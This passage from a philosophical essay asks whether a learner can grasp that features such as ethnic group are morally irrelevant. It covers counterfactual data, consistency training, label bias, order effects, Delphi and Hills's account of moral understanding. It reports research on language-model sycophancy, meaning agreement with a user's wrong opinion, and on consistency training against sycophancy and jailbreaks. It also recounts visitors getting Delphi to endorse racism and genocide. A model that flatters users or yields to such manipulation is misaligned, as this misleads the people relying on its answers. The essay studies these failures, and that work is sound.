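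Interpreting the word "would" also requires someone to make a moral decision about which consequences of group membership the predictor may use. If members of one group have worse kidneys because they have had worse housing, changing a patient's group might also change the patient's need. A strict reading of the condition would then forbid the predictor to respond to that part of the need, which is not what the hospital wanted.

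Adding edited copies of the training cases is a more direct approach. For each description $x_i$ with verdict $y_i$, a person writes an altered version $x_i'$, decides on its verdict $y_i'$, and trains the learner on both:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\ell\big(f(x_i'),y_i'\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single case. In the records where need and group always coincide, swapping the two patients' groups and keeping the verdict produces the missing cases, where need and group differ. Group then matches the verdict in half of the cases, so its pulls cancel and its weight stays at zero, as the weekday's did.

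*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) tested edits that change the correct answer. Models had to decide whether one sentence (the premise) supports a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. A model that read only the hypotheses got 69% of the original test cases right, which should be impossible without clues in the wording. When it trained on both the original and revised sentences, its score fell to 44%, because the same hypothesis now had different correct answers depending on the premise.

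Including revised examples in the training data made models that read both sentences more accurate on revised test cases and slightly less accurate on original ones. Models trained on 8,300 original examples scored 77.8% on original test cases and 55.4% on revised ones. Those trained on the same number of examples, original and revised mixed, scored 73.5% and 67.1%. Training on 500,000 original examples gave 64.3% on the revised cases, still below the mixture. But the revised test cases came from the same sort of editing as the revised training cases, so some of the gain may reflect the editors' habits.

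Small edits also add little variety. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that such edits lead to simplistic changes, and they used a language model to generate looser rewrites. Training on these rewrites made models more accurate at judging whether a text is positive or negative, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. In some settings, it also worked better than training on hand-made edits.

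For moral cases, the bigger difficulty is deciding which features to edit. If an editor swaps the patients' groups but not their postcodes, the learner can still use postcode as a proxy for group. If an editor moves every case from Tuesday to Monday and keeps the verdicts, the learner will learn something false about the case where a dose was promised for Tuesday, because the day matters there.

### Training language models to ignore a cue

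Developers now use a relative of edited copies on language models. Models often agree with an opinion that the user has stated even when it is wrong, a fault known as sycophancy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took multiple-choice questions and made a "wrapped" copy of each, in which the user says that they prefer a particular wrong answer. They then trained the model to treat the wrapped question like the clean one, in two ways. Bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on the answers. The model first answers the clean question, and training then minimises

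$$-\log p_\theta\big(y_{\text{clean}}\mid p_{\text{wrapped}}\big)$$

so that the same answer $y_{\text{clean}}$ becomes likely when the user's opinion is present. Activation consistency training works on the model's internal numerical states, $h$, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2$$

This averages over the layers $l$ and the positions $t$ in the text that follows the opinion and is identical in both prompts. $\theta_0$ is the model before training. Neither method requires anyone to supply the right answer.

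The results below are the share of test questions on which each model avoided the wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

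The gains are about ten percentage points or more for the Gemma models and much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had less room to improve. Accuracy on the unmodified questions changed little in most cases. The results show that developers can train a model to disregard a chosen cue, but they don't show how well this carries over to moral verdicts, because the questions are factual.

A 2026 successor changes which answers the model learns from. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model answer the wrapped question itself, and have a frozen copy that sees only the clean question score each word of the answer. Training then lowers

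$$\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

which is the gap between how likely the model finds a word given the wrapped question $\tilde{x}$ and how likely the frozen copy finds it given the clean question $x$. Across three model families, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for ordinary training on prepared answers. The method also largely avoided the losses of general ability that ordinary training sometimes caused, which included a drop of 28 points on a mathematics test.

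All these tests used opinions that were wrong. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, asked what happens when the user is right. They applied four consistency methods to two small models and compared cues on questions that the models got wrong without a cue. A cue naming the correct answer lost about as much influence as one naming another wrong answer. They had not planned that comparison, but they had predicted that every method would weaken correct cues, and every method did. When they changed the training targets to depend on whether the cue was right, this mainly weakened the training as a whole.

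The position of the cue also mattered. The training prompts put the user's opinion before the question. Among cues of similar initial strength, training on internal states removed 82% of the errors one model made by following the cue when the cue came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. The evidence comes from models with 2 and 8 billion parameters giving one-letter answers, and larger models might do better. Still, a system that has learned to discount an opinion in one place has learned something much narrower than the general principle that opinions are not reasons.

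It would also be wrong for the model to learn that a user's opinions are never relevant. If a nurse tells the model that she thinks Harding is sicker than the chart suggests, her opinion is evidence about Harding's need. Consistency training gives the model no reason to treat that remark differently from a casual preference for Bielski.

Consistency training also doesn't improve the model's answers to clean questions. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, acknowledges that consistency training can amplify sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues describe the experiment behind this, in which Africa and Mani (2026) applied several versions of the training to models that were already sycophantic and made them more so. If a model already favours one ethnic group when the question is clean, teaching it to answer every version of the question the same way will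 make that preference harder to remove.

### How much of this is learning from data

Comparing environments comes closest to learning from data alone, because the name of the hospital is a recorded fact and nobody has to tell the learner that ethnic group is suspect. But a person still has to choose how to divide the data into environments. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a random split produces no useful differences, while a split on an arbitrary variable can destroy the stability that the method is meant to detect. The person also has to assume that the stable features are the ones that ought to decide the verdict. In the second of the two histories above, the stable feature is ethnic group, and the method would correctly identify it as the feature the nurses had followed.

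With counterfactual invariance, edited copies and consistency training, a person decides before training which features should not matter, and the learner learns to ignore them. This is often sensible. A hospital, for example, has better reasons to ignore ethnic group than any pattern in its old records could provide. But a system trained this way has not discovered that ethnic group is irrelevant, even if it gives the same verdict for both groups.

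Language models complicate the matter because they have read much more than the ward's records. The theorem of Lin and colleagues applies to a single pool of features and verdicts, but a model that has read thousands of arguments against racial discrimination has other information that could settle whether need or group should determine the verdict. In one sense the model learned this from data too, but those data include people's explicit statements about which features should count.

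## When the verdicts being learned are themselves biased

If the nurses at every hospital favour the same ethnic group to the same degree, comparing hospitals will not reveal the prejudice. Their verdicts then contain label bias, which is a systematic error in the human judgements a system learns from. A system that fits those verdicts well will reproduce the error.

### A push that is the same everywhere

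Suppose the nurses now score each patient's claim to the dose from 0 to 10, and that ethnic group has no bearing on the correct score. Without noticing, every nurse adds one point for patients from one particular group. The recorded score is then

$$y = y^* + b\,a,\qquad y^* = w\,x+\varepsilon$$

- $y$ is the score the nurse wrote down, and $y^*$ is the correct score.
- $x$ is the patient's need, and $w$ is how much need ought to count.
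- $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that properly affects the claim. It averages zero and has no connection with need or group.
- $a$ is 1 if the patient belongs to the favoured group and 0 otherwise.
- $b$ is the push, which here is one point.

At any hospital $e$, the average recorded score for patients with a given need and group is

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,a,e]=w\,x+b\,a$$

The hospital does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so a rule that gives the favoured group an extra point predicts the verdicts equally well at every hospital. A method that keeps stable predictors will therefore keep that rule.

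The correct rule may even fail the same test. Suppose the favoured group makes up 80% of patients at one hospital and 40% at another, and need is unrelated to group at both. If the learner uses only need, patients with the same need score on average 0.8 points too high at the first hospital and 0.4 too high at the second. No rule based on need alone fits both hospitals, but a rule that also uses group does. Comparing the hospitals was supposed to remove the irrelevant feature, but it gives the learner a reason to keep it.

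Held-out cases don't help, because the same nurses scored them. At the second hospital, a learner that ignores group will have an average squared error at least 0.24 higher than one that has learned the prejudice. More nurses won't help either. If one nurse's score has a typical random error of two points, averaging 100 independent scores reduces that error to 0.2 but leaves the one-point push unchanged.

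The records alone can't even show that the push is an error, because they would look the same if group membership really were worth a point. To tell the difference, someone needs either a set of verdicts known to be sound or an independent reason to think group membership is irrelevant. Comparing nurses would help if the push varied, for instance if those at one hospital had no prejudice, so it matters how uniform the distortions in human judgement are.

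### Order effects and disgust

Psychologists have found many irrelevant influences on moral judgement, though some of these findings have held up much better than others. One of the more robust findings is that the order in which people read cases affects how they judge them. Researchers usually test this with the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the Push case, you can save the five only by pushing someone into the boxcar's path. People who read Push first tend to judge Switch more harshly than people who read Switch first.

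The "expertise defense", described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, holds that findings about untrained people tell us little about experts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by giving philosophers and two comparison groups the same cases in different orders. The table shows the share of each group that rated Switch and Push equally good or bad, as reported in Schwitzgebel's *Instability of Philosophers' Judgments* (2011).

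| Respondents | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs who work on ethics | 50% | 75% |

In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether expertise and reflection would reduce the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to think about other versions of each case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem, or who said they already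 had a stable opinion about it.

Wording had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster expected to kill several hundred people and chose between a safe programme and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options stated how many people would die, compared with 32% when they stated how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

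Some psychologists think this may be rational, because people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should produce the same pattern in the second problem each person saw, but the choices there moved towards an even split. They don't rule out another rational explanation.

An order effect becomes label bias if the researcher always presents the cases in the same order. On a seven-point scale where higher means worse, participants gave Switch an average of 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. Switch would therefore look a full point worse in a data set where Push always came first than in one where Switch did. Shuffling the order would give about 3.7. That score may not be correct, but order would no longer shift all the scores in the same direction. Shuffling works because the researcher already regards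 order as irrelevant and can control it.

The evidence about disgust is much weaker. Several well-known experiments suggested that people judge wrongdoing more severely when something unrelated, such as a bad smell, disgusts them. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, meaning that a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen control about 53% of the time. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the effect to −0.01. A later test with 1,412 participants, *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, found no direct effect on severity, even among people who are especially sensitive to their bodily states. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) still describes the wider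 debate as unresolved, but disgust from an unrelated source is a poor example of a large, reliable influence on moral judgment.

### Wording and omission in language models

Language models might inherit the biases in human verdicts. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others costs and benefits against moral rules. The models named in the preprint are GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers asked the models either to give advice or to answer as a participant would.

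The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake. In the dilemmas about rules, they showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. A preregistered second study, with 490 participants according to the preprint by Cheung and colleagues, found this again. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no".

These two tendencies are easy to confuse because "no" often means doing nothing. Reversing the question separates them. Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague has made a minor mistake with a drug, and asks a model "Should I report her?" and, on another occasion, "Should I keep quiet?" A model that prefers inaction will answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, while a model that prefers "no" will give that answer to both, recommending silence the first time and reporting the second. PsyPost notes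 in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that people do not show this yes-or-no bias.

So the models had not just copied a bias in ordinary human verdicts. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general text predictor to a particular use, and concluded that both biases probably arise when developers fine-tune models as chatbots. This stage relies heavily on answers that people write or rate. If those people reward caution, a model might learn to say "no" when in doubt, though the comparison doesn't establish this. It does suggest that training meant to improve a model's answers can introduce a bias.

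### Who says that a factor is irrelevant?

Hardly anyone would defend the yes-or-no bias. The nurse faces the same choice however she words her question, so advice that changes with the wording must be wrong at least once. Omission bias is harder to dismiss because philosophers disagree about whether harming someone is worse than allowing the same harm. If it is, a preference for inaction may be a proper response to a morally relevant feature. Comparing the models with people shows that the models prefer inaction more strongly, but not how strong that preference should be.

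This problem was at the centre of a dispute about brain scans. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, found that cases like Push engage brain areas associated with emotion more than cases like Switch do. He and the philosopher Peter Singer argued that such findings undermine deontological intuitions, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. In its most plausible form, the argument runs as follows:

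1. Our aversion to pushing someone responds to how close-up and personal the harm is.
2. Whether a harm is close-up and personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So the aversion responds to something morally irrelevant, and we should not trust it.

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, objects that the argument depends entirely on its second premise, which no brain scan supports. That premise is a moral judgement, which people reach by thinking about cases in the ordinary way. Anyone who accepts it already has a reason to distrust the aversion, whichever part of the brain produces it. Without it, the argument would rest only on the emotional or evolved origin of the intuition, and the conclusion wouldn't follow, since an emotional reaction may be a reaction to something that matters. Discrediting one set of intuitions also wouldn't show that the rival set is right, because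 intuitions based only on results may miss something relevant.

Greene accepts that the argument needs a moral premise, but argues that the science is still useful because people often don't know what influences their judgements. His later experiments identified one such influence as "personal force", roughly the use of one's own muscles to harm the victim directly. Few people who condemn pushing would give that as their reason. Similarly, a court that believes race should not affect sentences needs statistics to find out whether it does.

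Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study shows where each side is right. It included a Drop case, in which you pull a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. On the seven-point scale, the average ratings were 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch. Push differs from Drop by 0.8 points, and the main difference between the cases is physical contact. Drop differs from Switch by the same amount, mainly because Drop uses the victim's death as a means of saving the others. Most philosophers would call the effect of contact a bias, while many would defend the effect of using someone as a means. The experiment measures both effects in the same way, and its results provide no evidence that only one of them is an error.

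Greene's reply is convincing where people agree on the moral premise, as with race or the wording of a question, but it does not help with omission, where the premise itself is disputed. In the formula for the nurses' scores, an experiment can estimate the total effect of $a$ on $y$, but deciding how much of that effect belongs in $y^*$ requires a moral judgement.

### Delphi and the verdicts of a crowd

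Delphi is the best-known attempt to learn morality from a very large number of verdicts. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in 2021, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues later described it in full in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came mainly from educated, white American crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

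Delphi was good at predicting what such people would say. On new examples from the same collection, it matched their verdicts 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% to 79.5% for general models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which had no such training. It also handled changes of context. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. In a test with 259 situations of varying complexity, adding context always moved its verdict in the same direction as people's.

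Delphi could also be absurd. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it called spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's own children wasteful, but spending $15 million okay. Visitors soon got it to make racist and sexist statements and even to approve of genocide. The website added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards it required visitors to accept terms before asking anything.

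Jiang and colleagues then measured Delphi's social biases. They combined 38 rights, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The rate was about 6% for socioeconomic identities, with poor and homeless people faring worst, and zero for gender and sexual orientation.

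A score of 92.8% could not have revealed this, because the test verdicts came from the same sort of people as the training verdicts. Jiang and colleagues found the problem by applying a standard from outside the data, that everyone has these rights.

The researchers also used people's judgement to reduce the bias. They selected 78,131 questions that visitors had asked on the website, many of them about gender, race and other identities, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. Delphi+, a new version also trained on these corrections, disagreed with 0.7% of the statements about rights. The added verdicts still came from a crowd, but the researchers decided which subjects needed more of them.

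### Can coherence correct a bias?

A defender of learning can reply that a system usually learns biased verdicts alongside many others. If the biased verdicts conflict with most of the others, a learner that looks for a simple overall pattern should discount them. The standard philosophical model of such correction is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which one starts with judgements about cases, looks for principles that fit them, and revises either the judgements or the principles until they agree. A firmly held principle can thus overturn a verdict that seemed obvious.

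Ordinary statistical learning can do something like this. Suppose nurses score ten kinds of claim equally often, including claims to drugs, beds and visiting hours, and add a point for the favoured group only when scoring claims to drugs. A learner that must give group membership the same weight in every decision will estimate that weight at only 0.1 points, and a modest penalty on weights will reduce it to zero. The learner will then score claims to drugs more fairly than the nurses did.

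However, this correction does not distinguish bias from justified exceptions. A learner flexible enough to represent "group, when the decision is about a drug" can relearn the bias, and modern networks are very flexible. A learner too rigid to do so will also remove justified exceptions. If the day matters in only one kind of decision, because a doctor promised a patient Tuesday's dose, the same procedure may remove the day's influence there too. And if the nurses favour the group in all ten kinds of decision, the simplest pattern in their verdicts is a principle of favouring it, so seeking coherence preserves the prejudice.

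Something similar may happen to people. Many philosophers explain the difference between Push and Switch by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. According to *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), 62% of philosophers in the 2012 experiment who saw Switch first later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of two pairs of cases favored the doctrine both times, 70% endorsed it, compared with 28% when the order worked against it both times. The philosophers seem to have adjusted their principle to fit verdicts that the order had influenced.

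That result is shaky, because the larger follow-up did not reproduce it. There, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find a related effect among non-philosophers. The doctrine treats Push and Drop alike, yet 60% of those who had read Push endorsed it, compared with 50% of those who had read Drop. It looks as though the physical contact in Push made that case seem worse, and some participants then adopted a principle that fit their verdict but is not about contact.

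Jiang and colleagues built Delphi-Hybrid, a system that explicitly searches for coherence among moral verdicts. It collects Delphi's verdicts on a whole situation, on its parts and on paraphrases of it, then adds verdicts derived from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which include "do not kill". It marks every pair of verdicts that cannot both be right and uses an optimisation procedure to find the most consistent overall set. Its final verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" is negative.

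The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on a collection of morally charged questions meant to trip it up, and 2.0% worse on the crowd's ordinary verdicts. A system that corrects biased labels will agree less with the crowd, so some loss on the ordinary verdicts is expected. But bad rules would also reduce agreement, so the loss alone doesn't show that the hybrid corrected any bias.

This system combines statistical learning with rules from a philosopher's theory, and the researchers decided how to apply those rules and which verdicts conflict. A learner given just the crowd's verdicts could make them more consistent, but when two conflict, it could only favour the one that fits more of the others.

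### Arguments against prejudice in the training text

The stronger defense of learning is that a language model might be able to correct the biased verdicts in one part of its training text using the criticism in another. The text contains a great deal of prejudice, but also court judgments, sermons, novels and newspaper columns that attack prejudice and explain what is wrong with it.

Delphi offers some evidence that a model can learn from criticism of bias as well as from the bias itself. When Jiang and colleagues changed "have the right" to "should have the right" in statements such as "Homeless people have the right to own property", disagreement fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. They infer that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their biases. This is plausible, but the original wording can be read as a claim about how things are, and a system that rejects it may be describing an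 unjust world rather than approving of it. The researchers had also deliberately added about 28,000 examples from a collection about social bias to Delphi's training data, so the improvement doesn't show what ordinary text alone would have achieved.

Exposure to criticism also does not reliably teach a model to disregard group membership. Xu, Zhu and Yan put ethical dilemmas involving protected attributes, such as race and gender, to nine language models in 50,400 trials. These attributes affected every model's choices. The open-source models more strongly preferred marginalised groups, so any criticism they had absorbed may have reversed the influence of these attributes instead of removing it. Whether that preference is a bias or a defensible response to disadvantage is again a moral question.

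The mixed results are unsurprising given how these models learn. In initial training, a language model learns to predict the next word, which means predicting prejudiced words in a prejudiced text and critical words in a critical one. Nothing in this objective makes the model favour an argument against prejudice over the verdicts the argument criticises. Fine-tuning can change this, but then the developers and the people who rate answers decide which side should prevail.

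Richter (2026) argues more generally in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that training a neural network can reinforce a behaviour but cannot examine whether the norm behind it is justified. He is right about the training process, since an error measure compares outputs with a target and does not test whether the target is right. But a trained model that has learned to continue moral arguments can apply one to the ward's scores and write that an extra point for ethnic group is indefensible, even though no step in its training assessed that claim.

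One could still call this statistical learning, because the model acquired the ability by fitting regularities in text. But the model may just be repeating the most common conclusion in that text. In that case, it would defend the extra point if most writers in the corpus had defended it. To correct the nurses for a better reason, the model would have to respond to the content of the argument about ethnic group and need, regardless of how many writers had accepted it.

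## What understanding the irrelevance of a feature would add

Two nurses, Ruth and Nadia, both ignore surnames when they decide who gets the drug. Ruth does it from habit, because she trained on a ward where the charts had numbers instead of names and she never got used to reading the names. Nadia reads them, but she understands that a surname has no bearing on how much a patient needs the drug or on any other claim the patient has to it. On ordinary records they make the same decisions, and an inspector couldn't tell the two nurses apart even after reviewing years of them.

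Now suppose that a patient named Bielski died last month of a reaction to this drug, and that the tendency to react runs in families. When another Bielski arrives, Ruth doesn't read his name and gives him the drug. Nadia first asks whether the two men were related, because his name is a clue that the drug may be dangerous for him. She still doesn't count surnames for or against people, and this one matters to her only because of the danger to the patient.

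Nadia can also ignore irrelevant features that nobody has mentioned to her. If the hospital starts recording which newspaper each patient reads, she ignores it from the start, while Ruth has no habit about newspapers and might be swayed. And if a manager proposes using alphabetical order whenever two patients need the drug equally, Nadia can object that patients whose names come late in the alphabet would lose every time, and suggest tossing a coin, while Ruth's habit gives her no reason to offer against the proposal.

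### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills gave an influential account of what Nadia has in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), which asks what is wrong with taking moral views on trust. In her example, Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend told her so. Hills grants that Eleanor knows this but denies that she understands it. *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem* (Routley 2024) explains that, on Hills's view, understanding matters because it is vital to virtue and to morally worthy action. Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, quotes Hills's contrast between a person who is "her own moral compass" and one who merely has access to a compass. A system that developers have trained to ignore ethnic group is in something like Eleanor's position, since somebody else worked out that the feature doesn't count.

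*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) lists the six abilities that Hills ties to understanding why something is so. Let $p$ be the proposition that the surname makes no difference to who should get the dose. Let $q$ be the reason, which is that only need and promises give anyone a claim to this dose, and the surname affects neither. Let $p'$ and $q'$ be a similar but not identical proposition and reason.

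| Ability on Hills's list | What it means for the surname |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why $p$ | Follow a colleague who explains why surnames don't count |
| Explain why $p$ in your own words | Explain it to Mr Bielski, who suspects that a Polish name put him second |
| Conclude $p$ from $q$ | Hear what gives a patient a claim to the dose, and conclude that surnames don't count |
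| Conclude $p'$ from $q'$ | Hear what gives a visitor a claim to the one bed in the relatives' room, and conclude that the visitor's job doesn't count |
| Given $p$, supply $q$ | Hear only that nurses must ignore surnames, and work out why |
| Given $p'$, supply $q'$ | Hear only that nurses must ignore visitors' jobs, and work out why |

For irrelevance, a seventh ability is worth adding, though the others arguably imply it. This is the ability to notice when $q$ is false and stop relying on $p$. Nadia does this when the second Bielski arrives. She had ignored surnames because they had no connection with anything that mattered, but now one surname does have such a connection.

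Understanding why a feature is irrelevant also differs from understanding why, say, a promise counts. A case has a few features that matter and countless others that don't, and nobody keeps a separate explanation for the newspaper, the curtains and the day of the week. Nadia has a single explanation of what gives a patient a claim, and enough general knowledge to see whether anything connects a new feature to it. Dishaw proposes in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that in moral understanding people sometimes grasp the support a fact gives to an action, rather than an explanation of why a moral claim is true. This description fits Nadia well, since she grasps how need supports giving someone the drug and sees that a surname gives no such support.

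Some of the general knowledge she uses isn't moral. She has to know that relatives often share a surname and that drug reactions can be inherited. A nurse who had never heard of inherited reactions would make Ruth's mistake without sharing Ruth's lack of moral understanding, so a failure on a case like this may only show a gap in factual knowledge.

The word "similar" in Hills's list raises a further difficulty. Whoever tests the fourth ability must first decide which cases are similar in the respects that matter, and Hare's demand for consistency could not supply that judgement. An examiner who thinks that visitors with important jobs deserve the bed would mark Nadia's answer wrong. Although the result is only as reliable as the examiner's view of relevance, the test still has some value, because the examiner needs that view only to mark the answers, and Nadia has to reach hers without being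 told it.

### Understanding as moral knowledge

Hills separates understanding from knowledge, and some philosophers think this is a mistake. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience. Semler quotes her complaint that such an account "conflates having moral understanding and having the ability to articulate it". According to the 2025 paper *Idealization in moral understanding*, even a gut feeling that something is wrong counts as moral understanding on Sliwa's view.

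Riaz (2014) takes a related position in *Moral understanding and knowledge*. On this view, understanding why an action is wrong is knowing why it is wrong, and there is no separate mental state of "grasping". Riaz allows that understanding comes in degrees. If somebody tells Ruth in one sentence that surnames don't affect need, she understands a little about why she should ignore them, and Nadia understands more.

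Ruth's habit of filtering out surnames doesn't meet Sliwa's standard for moral understanding. The habit gives the right result on ordinary records but the wrong one when a name is a clue to a danger, so it is not by itself an ability to know right from wrong. Hills would reach the same conclusion because the habit includes none of the abilities on her list.

A system might ignore the newspaper on the first morning, stop for the second Bielski and respect the dose promised for Tuesday, but be unable to explain any of this. Sliwa and Hills disagree about whether it would have moral understanding. Sliwa can say that it would, provided its verdicts amount to knowledge. For Hills, its understanding is at best partial, because it can draw the right conclusions but can't follow or give an explanation.

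Sliwa's proviso about knowledge is demanding, because most philosophers hold that to know something you must believe it and not be right by luck. An enormous table of correct verdicts for the ward would have no beliefs, even though it would never be wrong. Anyone applying her view to a machine therefore has to ask whether the machine has beliefs, a question that a tester using Hills's list can postpone.

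The opposite of the silent expert is a system that fluently explains why surnames don't matter but changes its verdict when someone swaps them. Neither Hills nor Sliwa would say that it understands, Hills because it fails to draw the conclusion that its own reasons support, and Sliwa because it gets the case wrong.

### Responding to reasons without stating them

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn makes the silent expert seem less strange. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes what adults have taught him, that Jim belongs to his owner and that helping him is theft. He sets out to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and concludes that he is a bad boy. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck still deserves moral credit because he has come to respond to Jim as a person through their time together, and Jim's being a person is what makes it right to help him. Huck would never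 give that reason, because he thinks he has done wrong.

Huck treats Jim's legal status as decisive when he explains himself, but he acts as though it were irrelevant. An examiner who only asked Huck for his reasons would classify him with the slave-catchers.

Sliwa rejects this account of moral credit, although she doesn't require people to be able to put their reasons into words either. In *Moral worth and moral knowledge* (2016), she argues that a morally worthy action must be motivated by concern for doing what is right and by knowledge that the action is right. Huck can hardly know that he is acting rightly while he believes the opposite. Another reading is that Huck helps Jim merely because he is fond of him. Knowing how Huck would treat a runaway he didn't know, or one he disliked, would help to decide whether this reading is correct, though his own account of himself wouldn't settle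 it.

Psychologists have looked for the same gap between verdicts and reasons in the laboratory. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, used a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once. Both are willing, they use two forms of contraception, nobody finds out, and they feel closer afterwards. When people condemned the act and mentioned a harm, an interviewer pointed out that the story had excluded it. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, report that 20% of participants in that study said at first that the act was acceptable. After the interviewer had challenged their reasons, 32% said so and 68% still condemned it.

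Many participants admitted that they couldn't explain their judgments. According to *Moral dumbfounding*, a set of lecture slides from 2023–24, they made 38 such statements about Julie and Mark, but only two about Heinz, a man in another story who must decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife. Jonathan Haidt told The Believer that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes".

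Royzman and colleagues think the interviews created most of this effect. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret scored 83, but the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer scored 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences scored 20. So the students had a reason to condemn the act, since they expected it to do harm even though the story said it wouldn't.

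The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of the 19 who heard the counterarguments changed their minds, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt that the act was wrong. Although this looked like dumbfounding, all 21 still doubted that the act would have no bad consequences. Ten of them had also cited a rule against incest. Seven of those ten disowned their reasons after the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred, even though a lack of harm doesn't answer an objection based on a rule. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most of the students said they had felt under pressure or had assumed they had to answer as if the act were harmless. In a third study, which accounted for beliefs about harm and for moral standards, the estimated rate of dumbfounding was about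 zero.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) still find some dumbfounding. In two of the studies in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, they report rates of 16% and 20%, or 24% and 32% if they also count people who simply declared that the act was wrong. They note that the original study had never been peer reviewed or directly replicated. The 68% figure is almost certainly too high, and the true rate seems to depend a good deal on how researchers ask.

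This dispute doesn't need settling here. Haidt holds that people's firm verdicts don't rest on the reasons they offer, while Royzman and colleagues hold that people have good reasons but disown them under mild pressure from an interviewer. On either account, a person's failure to state a reason is poor evidence that no reason guided the verdict, and it would be odd to hold machines to a stricter rule. Hills's list is still usable, because five of its six abilities involve following an explanation, or working out a verdict from a reason or a reason from a verdict, which a patient examiner could test without an interrogation. But it would be unwise to judge understanding solely by the second ability, explaining in your own words.

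### Could a machine respond to moral reasons?

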